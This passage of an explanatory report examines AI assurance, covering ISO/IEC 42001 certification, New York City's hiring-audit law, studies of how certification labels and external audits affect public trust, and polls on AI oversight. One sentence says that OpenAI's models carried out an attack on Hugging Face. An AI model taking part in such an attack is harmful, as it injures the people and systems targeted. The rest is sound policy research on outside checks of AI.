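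1. **Preparation.** The bank decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. It writes an AI policy, sets objectives, assigns responsibilities, and assesses the risks and the effects on people. It also audits itself.
2. **Stage 1.** An outside auditor spends a day or two on the bank's documents and the design of its system, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. The auditor might ask to see the written assessment of how the loan software could harm applicants.
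3. **Stage 2.** Over about one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff and watches the processes in operation, for instance by following a recent complaint from start to finish.
4. **Certificate and follow-up.** The certificate lasts three years, and the auditor returns annually, as Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains. The certifier can suspend or withdraw it.

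In the certificate, the certifier states that the bank's management system meets the standard within the scope the bank chose. BSI (2024), a British certifier, describes its certificate as "confirming effective implementation". The scope is the first thing to check, because a bank could certify its customer-service chatbot and leave out its lending.

Even a certificate that covers lending doesn't show that the loan decisions are good, because the bank sets its own objectives. One bank might aim to reject no more than 5% of applicants who would have repaid, find that it rejects 12%, record the failure and start fixing it. Another might set the limit at 20% and meet it. Both could be certified, and only the first would have a failure on record. Certifiers treat assessment of the AI product itself as separate, and BSI (2025) lists it as a different service.

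The certificate is still of some use. A bank should fail certification if nobody is responsible for its loan software or nobody records complaints. Such a bank would also be slow to notice that its software had begun to reject the wrong people.

### Auditing what a system does

An audit of outputs looks at the decisions themselves. For hiring software, a common measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

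impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.

If the software selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another, the ratio of the second group's selection rate to the first's is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

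The ratio of 0.67 means that, among these 200 applicants, the software selected people from the second group two-thirds as often as people from the first, but it doesn't show why. The software might penalise something irrelevant to the job, or the groups might differ in relevant experience. With so few applicants, the gap could also be due to chance. If the software were equally likely to select people from both groups, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same two selection rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

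A ratio of 1 would not prove that the software was fair or useful either, because software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. The ratio also covers only the groups that the auditor compares, so an audit of race and sex can miss discrimination against older or disabled applicants.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent bias audits for commercial software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has banned employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

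The best-known study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024). In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a job seeker might. The researchers verified what the students found and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

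The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, so we can't conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't see how it weighs the output. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, lawyers said that some clients had dropped their audit plans after the final rules came out, on the grounds that humans were involved enough.

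The researchers listed seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The right-hand column gives a plausible reading of the law in each case.

| Possible reason | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It uses one but decided that the law doesn't apply | Only if it decided wrongly |
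| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done but chose not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not as regards the notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

An outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation the researchers called "null compliance." If the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance. If it covered 300, the same 18 would mean 6%. Asking the employers helped little, since 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them, which may have been true.

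Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A single violation could cost at most about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 might help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. The published audits were probably not a fair sample. Only nine of the 386 ratios that the researchers collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level.

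### What later auditors found

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count toward the 53%.

Many of the audits were poor evidence whatever their results. The law allows invented "test data" when there is too little data from real applicants. Some audits used it, and a few of these relied on scores from a random-number generator. Employers could also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an employer might publish an audit that included none of its own applicants. For tools that score people, the law requires audits to compare the share of each group that scores above the median,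 even though an employer might interview only the top few per cent.

Missing information was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example of 30 and 20 selections there were another 50 applicants whose group nobody had recorded. If all 50 belonged to the second group and the software rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 20/150 and its ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. If the software selected them all, the rate would be 70/150, higher than the first group's. Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for the real audits and found that, under an extreme assumption like this, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants were spread across groups like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

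In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how well the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors checked the same bias audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

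The agency had also relied on complaints to find violations. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that the agency received very few complaints and had not checked whether its system was missing any. When the state's auditors placed test calls to the city's hotline, 75% went to the wrong place. The small number of complaints was therefore as hard to interpret as the small number of audits.

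The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This could help a great deal, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can judge whether the software carries less weight than the recruiter's own judgment. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by November 2026 the agency had a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, and was paying particular attention to algorithmic decisions.

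The city could also change the law to require every large employer to file a short yearly statement, even one that said "we use this tool, but the law doesn't cover it because our recruiters give it less weight than interviews". A missing statement would then be a clear violation, and the city could investigate false ones. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a related reform, which would require employers to submit every audit to a public archive.

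Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they publish anything. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices instead of audits, but lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That gives employers a reason to test their software and keep the results, whereas New York's law gives them a reason to hide bad results.

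### The case for independent certification

Unlike the employers who hid their audits, companies that use AI carefully would like people to know what they do. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that these companies can't prove they are careful. Brundage and colleagues described the same problem among AI developers, and the economist George Akerlof described it in the used-car market, where sellers of good cars can't get a fair price because buyers fear a "lemon".

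Publishing more information may not help a careful company. If it documents its system's weaknesses, competitors and anyone who wants to sue it can use that information against it, while a company that says little avoids this risk. Investors also have difficulty judging AI risks. In a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, only 14% rated their own ability to assess these risks as good, although 73% expected companies that handle AI more responsibly to do better financially.

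The paper proposes that independent bodies certify AI systems in use, in several tiers. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already have, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require evidence that the system benefits people. The paper compared ten existing standards, laws and tools and concluded that none did all of this. It rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" for independent assurance but "none" for evidence of real-world impact and for giving the market a usable signal.

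The paper's account of the problem is convincing, but the evidence that certification would help comes mostly from other industries. Its best example is SOC 2, an audit of how securely a company handles its customers' data. No law requires it, but it became practically compulsory for many suppliers because large business customers insisted on it. The same pressure could work when a hospital is choosing between two vendors. It would do less for the patient, who doesn't choose the software, or for a job applicant, who is unlikely to turn down an employer because its screening tool has no certification label. For those people, certification would help most if governments or insurers required it of the organizations that use the AI.

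### How a certificate can mislead

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is somewhat harder for a careless company to get, since a company with no procedures would have to create them. But it is much less useful for telling excellent procedures from adequate ones, and it gives little evidence about results. A better standard for hiring software would state which groups the auditor must compare, how much missing data is too much, and what result counts as a failure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer could therefore choose the auditor with the most convenient methods.

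Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which creates conflicts of interest. The standard for organisations that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 is ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025). It limits these conflicts by banning certifiers from advising clients on managing AI or doing clients' internal audits, even under another name. But a certifier that fails too many clients may still lose business to a more lenient one.

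Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Employers could have withheld failed audits, so the lack of published failures doesn't prove that the auditor was lenient. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that companies could capture their certifiers, and propose independent oversight and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same conclusions. A scheme could go further by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. It could also have a second auditor repeat a sample of their work, since the Comptroller's review of the 32 New York audits shows that a second review can find a lot.

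A label can also become outdated when the system changes. If a hospital's software passes an audit in January and the vendor replaces the model in March, the January results may no longer apply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should stay relevant for longer, because it covers how the hospital handles such changes, but it doesn't show that the new model works. In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13 of them. The other employers may have stopped using their tools or let their audits lapse. Even with both reports, readers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed, because the reports didn't give a version number.

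A label for a deployed system should name the version, the use it covers and the date of the test, and it should expire when the vendor or deployer makes a major change to the system. The certifier should also keep a public register that includes expired and withdrawn certificates, so that a patient or job applicant who sees an old label on a website can check whether it is still valid.

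## Measuring whether trust changes

A certification label can make people trust a product even if the certifier never looked at it. An audit, a pledge or a delayed model release can raise trust in the same way. To learn whether such measures work, researchers therefore have to ask whether people's opinions change and whether they change for a good reason. Most studies so far address only the first question.

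### Trust in a product, trust in a company, and use

People who tell a pollster that they trust AI may mean that a product works, that the company behind it behaves responsibly, or just that they are happy to use it. Researchers can ask about these separately. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of how the public sees AI, asked people whether they thought AI would be accurate, good for most people and safe to use. It asked separately how willing they were to depend on AI's decisions, let it use their data or share their feelings with it.

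The answers can differ even between a company and its main product. The polling firm Morning Consult uses "net trust", the share of people who trust something minus the share who distrust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives ChatGPT a net trust of 18 points among American adults, and its figures put OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at about 9.

AI use can also rise while trust falls. According to Laughlin, the share of Americans who use AI chatbots grew from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. People may use a tool they distrust because it saves time or because their employer expects it. A developer's customer growth therefore doesn't show that the public trusts it.

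More trust or more use is good only if the trust is warranted. Suppose a label persuades ten more people in every hundred to let an AI system read their medical scans. If the certifier gives the label only to sound systems, those ten people are probably better off. If half of the labelled systems are unsound, the label has misled about half of those ten people. An experiment that measured only trust or use would find the same ten-point gain in both cases. Likewise, a fall in trust is a good result if the company is careless.

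### Experiments on audits

In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, companies gained public approval by having their AI audited, but they gained less from auditing themselves than from an outside audit. The researchers gave participants information about audits and also used a conjoint design, which asks people to judge invented options whose features vary at random. Because the features vary at random, any consistent difference in people's choices must come from them.

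The participants' preference makes sense, since a company has a reason to judge itself leniently. But "external" covers very different arrangements. Under OpenAI's 2025 contracts, outside assessors needed written approval to publish, while Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. If people respond mainly to the word "external", a company can gain most of the added trust even when its contract gives assessors little independence.

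Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessment, and even to direct government testing. They also cite research from several other industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. In these studies, "more credible" means that people believed the claims more, whether or not they were true.

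### Experiments on labels

The first experiment on labels for AI was done in Switzerland. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed a group of 302 whose mix of ages and genders matched the Swiss census. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. The researchers asked, "how much would you trust the AI in the scenario presented?", on a scale from 0 to 100, and asked a similar question about willingness to use it. They then introduced a label, told participants that the AI had earned it, and asked again.

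Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones, but the study had no control group that answered twice without seeing a label. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers expected, or because it seemed inconsistent to learn something good about a product and not change the score.

In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing which participants saw a label. In their first two studies, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to choose whom to interview. The researchers measured trust in the system's competence separately from trust in its goodwill and integrity, using seven-point scales. The first study used a simple "trustworthy AI" label, and the second added a detailed one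 listing seven principles. The third study used the detailed label and also tested systems that evaluated university applications or recommended music and television series.

| Study | Participants | Gain in trust | Gain in willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 in Switzerland | 9.1 out of 100 | 8.4 out of 100 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | The same 302 | 6.6 out of 100 | 4.6 out of 100 |
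| De Almeida and colleagues, study 1, simple label | 128, mostly in Germany | Competence 0.95, goodwill 0.84, on a 7-point scale | 1.10 |
| Study 2, simple label | 232 in three groups, mostly in Germany | Competence 2.06, goodwill 1.53 | 2.21 |
| Study 2, detailed label | The same 232 | Competence 2.63, goodwill 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Study 3, detailed label | 846, nearly all in the UK | Competence 0.79, goodwill 0.94 | 0.64 |

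The effect is consistently positive, but its size varies. The simple label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 in the first study and by 2.06 in the second, although the researchers recruited people in the same way, through social media and direct messages. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.52 to 1.38 and 1.75 to 2.36, don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The third study is the best guide because it was the largest and its participants resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Its gain of 0.79 is about 13% of the scale's range, which is fairly close to the Swiss result.

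Even that figure may be too high for real products. In the third study, participants who saw no label read that the system "has not received a certification label", which few companies would say in an advertisement. The researchers also did not check whether participants had understood the label, and they acknowledge that the label's novelty may have affected the results.

None of these labels reflected a real check of an AI system. MyJob does not exist, so no panel of experts had examined it. The Swiss researchers used a real label, which requires an audit against 35 criteria, but the AI systems in their scenarios were hypothetical. Invented systems make sense in an experiment because they keep people's existing opinions of a brand from affecting their answers. But the results show that a label raises trust even when nobody has checked the system. A dishonest vendor could therefore expect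 about the same gain in trust as an honest one, at least until somebody exposed it.

The detailed label, which listed the seven principles, raised trust in competence by another 0.55 points compared with the simple label, and trust in goodwill by another 0.41, even though a careless company could print the same list. In the third study, the label worked about equally well for high-stakes and low-stakes systems. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people assume the certifier has already taken the risks into account. If so, a superficial check may win as much trust for a hiring system as for a music recommender, although the hiring system can do far more harm.

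Some of the Swiss interviewees worried that a label without figures on accuracy could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 thought that the label's "fair user interaction" category covered what they had expected from its name. In the survey, 81% preferred an AI system with the label, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

A label can also harm products that don't have one. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, each participant rated two systems. People who saw a label on only one system rated the unlabelled system's competence at 3.92 on average, while people who saw no labels rated the same system at 4.21. Willingness to use it was also lower, by a similar amount. This effect is useful if the unlabelled system failed its audit, but unfair if the vendor was too small to pay for an audit or the certifier had a long waiting list.

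### What people want from a certifier

The UK government commissioned research on how to explain AI assurance, the work of checking AI systems and communicating the results. Thinks Insight and Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes online focus groups with 35 people, who each attended two sessions, one week apart. The sample is too small to estimate effect sizes, but the research helps explain why labels work.

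Most participants relied on shortcuts such as a familiar brand, a friend's recommendation or a certificate. For most of them, knowing that someone had certified a product was enough, and they did not want to know how it had passed its checks. They cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They wanted an independent organisation with technical expertise to do it, and did not trust developers to check their own products. They liked the phrase "a certified product" but were suspicious of a product from "a certified AI company", because they assumed that the company would do the checks itself.

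Many of the less digitally confident participants would not trust a self-driving car even if it had a certificate, and many participants wanted to see other people use such a product first. People who unlocked their phones with facial recognition, however, had never felt the need for a certificate.

If most people look only for a trustworthy name, few will read the terms of METR's contract with Anthropic. That is reasonable, because nobody has time to investigate every product. But it means a certifier's honesty matters more than the wording of its certificate, and someone else has to watch the certifier.

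### Who the public trusts more than the companies

Morning Consult surveyed 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026 and asked whether various people and institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score of −14. Laughlin reports that hospitals and other healthcare providers scored −1, schools and universities −3, and banks −7. The federal government scored lower than the companies, at −28. Only 12% of respondents agreed that AI companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting harm.

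The government did much better in a survey of 1,690 US adults that the polling company Verasight ran on 18 and 19 June. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it and AI companies disagree about safety, while 16% chose the companies. Asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

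Both results can be right, because Morning Consult asked about using AI and Verasight asked about judging whether AI is safe. Someone who fears government surveillance may still prefer to have an official judge safety rather than a company. Morning Consult also let respondents distrust everyone, while Verasight required them to weigh the government against a company with an obvious interest in the answer.

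Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, asked 1,000 US adults on 18 August who should be responsible for monitoring AI safety (*People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). A federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration came first with 23%, followed by a coalition of AI technology leaders with 18% and an international board of industry experts with 13%, while 20% were not sure. The agency's lead over the coalition is small, and the respondents came from an online panel, not a random sample, so the order could easily be different among US adults as a whole. Support for the coalition was higher among people who used AI every day, at 29%.

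RAND put a similar question to 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a specific option, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a public-private one.

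Operating an AI system is a different job from overseeing one, so the question doesn't quite show whom people would trust to do the overseeing. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion, though some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. The statistical analysis is more informative about companies. For each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring, their odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" fell by about 9%, while their odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23%.

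| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Companies | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughlin | May 2026, 1,048 US adults | Can each be trusted to use AI responsibly? | −14 net | Healthcare −1; federal government −28 |
| Verasight | June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Who should have the final say in a safety dispute? | 16% | Government 49% |
| Verasight | Same survey | Who is trusted more to determine whether a model is safe? | Anthropic 14% | Government 30% |
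| Just Capital | August 2026, 1,000 US adults | Who should monitor AI safety? | Industry coalition 18% | Federal agency 23% |
| Sargent and colleagues | March–April 2025, 2,000 US adults | Who would you trust most to manage and operate advanced AI? | Moderate support | "None of the above", then partnerships |

The public's support for outside checks is clearer than its choice of checker. In the Verasight survey, 89% supported requiring companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review before release. But the reported answers to the disclosure question range from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with no neutral or "not sure" option. When Verasight asked who should have the final say and allowed "not sure" as an answer, 35% chose it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares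 five US surveys and finds the same pattern. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 37% took a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The 89% results therefore show that few people object to disclosure and review, but not that nine in ten have thought about them.

People are also suspicious of the companies' motives. In June, 43% of Verasight's respondents thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that most US adults think AI is developing too fast, but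 someone who trusts a particular company could think so too. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons also have a negative view of AI companies, though they dislike tobacco and gambling companies far more.

### Looking for reactions to real events

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public early in 2026, so comparing polls from April 2025 and April 2026 should reveal any large and lasting effect. Laughlin reports that Anthropic's net trust rose by 1.4 points over that year and OpenAI's fell by 2.2. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. With samples that size, chance alone could move Anthropic's score by roughly 2 to 5 points and OpenAI's by 3 to 8, so neither change is good evidence that opinion moved.

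Public trust in AI brands did not match experts' safety grades. Google's Gemini gained 6 points, the most of the ten brands in the comparison, although the AI Safety Index ranked Google DeepMind below both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini may have gained because more people encountered it or because the product improved.

Most people may not have heard enough about Anthropic to react to its safety measures. In March and April 2026, 73% of US adults had no opinion on whether to trust it. Suppose one person in ten learns about a safety measure and it raises their trust by 9 points out of 100, about as much as the Swiss label did. Average trust across the country would rise by only 0.9 points, which an ordinary poll couldn't detect.

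The Hugging Face attack received much more attention, but the polls that followed it mostly show how people felt afterward, not whether their feelings had changed. In August, a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 found that more than three in four did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg (*75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, The News International, 2026). If the attack had been the main cause, Altman should have been the least trusted, because his company's models carried it out. Young people who knew little about Amodei may have distrusted him simply because he runs an AI company.

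The polling group Navigator Research asked Americans for their view of AI in general before and after the White House Accord was signed on 29 September. In September, 42% were favourable and 51% unfavourable. On 1–5 October, 46% were favourable and 45% unfavourable, according to its *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). Net favourability therefore rose by 10 points. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could produce a change of about 8 points, so opinion probably improved somewhat.

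It would be wrong to credit the Accord, however. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, and news that it had fired three safety researchers broke two days after. Trust may also have been unusually low in September's poll, since Jacob Coxon's widely read warning came out that month. A before-and-after difference includes the effects of everything that happened in between, even events unrelated to safety, such as a popular product release.

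Comparing a company with its competitors would help. If trust in a company that took some step rose by 4 points while trust in its competitors rose by 3, most of the rise probably came from something that affected them all. But the step may also change trust in the competitors. In de Almeida and colleagues' third study, the label raised trust in the labelled system's competence by 0.79 and lowered trust in the unlabelled one's by about 0.3. The gap between the two systems would then be about 1.1, which overstates the label's benefit to the labelled system by more than a third.

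Pollsters would also need to ask about each company by name. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies as a group. The poll was taken on 13 November, after Anthropic had announced METR's new access and around the time OpenAI announced its four assessors, but it can't show whether people thought better of the companies that had given assessors access.

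Figures for app downloads and cancellations are available sooner than polls and record what people do instead of what they say. But they measure use, which depends on many things besides trust. People may download a free app, which takes seconds, out of curiosity because the company is in the news. Cancelling a paid subscription is stronger evidence because the customer gives something up, though some may cancel because a competitor has released a better model. Sign-ups can be even more misleading. When OpenAI closed its $200 plan to new subscribers in September, for example, new subscriptions would have collapsed whatever people thought of its safety record. To learn anything from such figures, researchers would need daily data for several companies and would have to check months later whether the customers who left had come back.

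Another approach is to ask people how they would react. In Just Capital's August survey, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each new model. Only 51% said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, including 18% who said it would do so a lot. Among people who used AI every day, 72% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, but only 54% said the same of the companies. Even among those who opposed a pause, 31% said it would increase their trust in the companies. These answers are predictions, and people often predict their own reactions badly. The question also concerned a general pause, so the answers are weak evidence about the effect of Anthropic's decision to delay one training run.

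### The study that is missing

An experiment could test whether people respond to the quality of an outside assessment or only to the news that one took place. It could be modeled on a study of elections, *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, in which Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans and randomly varied the features of election audits, such as who conducted them. How an audit was conducted affected voters' confidence much more than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors.

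A version for AI should use a real company and true facts, so that participants' answers bear on trust the company has or hasn't earned. Researchers could assign people at random to five groups:

| Group | What participants read about Anthropic |
|---|---|
| 1 | A neutral description of the company |
| 2 | The description, and the fact that an outside organisation, METR, assessed its research |
| 3 | The same as group 2, plus the strong terms: METR had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic could not veto its conclusions |
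| 4 | The same as group 2, plus the main weakness: Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| 5 | All of these facts |

Participants would then rate their trust in Anthropic's safety claims, their trust in its product and their willingness to use it. If trust rises as much in group 2 as in group 3, the announcement alone produces the increase, and the company gains no extra trust by offering good terms. If group 4 trusts Anthropic as much as group 3 does, people are ignoring facts that should worry them.

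Five more groups would read the equivalent facts about OpenAI and one of its assessors. For example, they might learn that Transluce keeps editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Researchers could then compare how much the full facts raise trust in each company:

response to quality = gain for the stronger arrangement − gain for the weaker one.

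Suppose the full facts raise average trust from 40 to 47 in the company with better arrangements and from 42 to 44 in the other. The gains are 7 and 2, so the response to quality is 5 points. Subtracting each company's starting level keeps its general popularity from deciding the result. If the response is close to zero, people are rewarding both companies about equally for arrangements of different quality.

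Someone has to decide before the study which arrangement is stronger, or the researchers could call any result warranted. Which one is stronger isn't obvious here, because Anthropic gives METR broader access but also has a very broad right to redact. A panel of experienced auditors from other industries could rank the terms without knowing which company had agreed to them. Neither the companies nor their assessors should pay for the study.

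The study would need to be larger than the experiments so far. Trust scores for high-stakes uses in the Swiss survey had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, of about 31 points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 600 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them. To have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two *gains*, they would need about 1,200 people in each of four groups, because all four averages are uncertain. The whole study would take about 8,400 people, which a large polling company could easily survey.

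Ratings given a minute after reading a paragraph may not last, so the researchers should ask again a few weeks later. They could also offer participants a free month of either company's chatbot to see whether anyone acts on what they learned. At the end, everyone should receive all the facts, because participants who read only the strengths or only the weaknesses would otherwise leave with a distorted picture.

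The same experiment could test whether the public punishes candour. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report had understated how fast the company's research was speeding up. One additional group could read only that finding, while another could also learn that Anthropic had invited METR's review and could not veto its conclusions. If trust falls equally in both groups, companies have little reason to invite an assessor who might criticise them. If it falls less in the second group, people give a company some credit for allowing the criticism.
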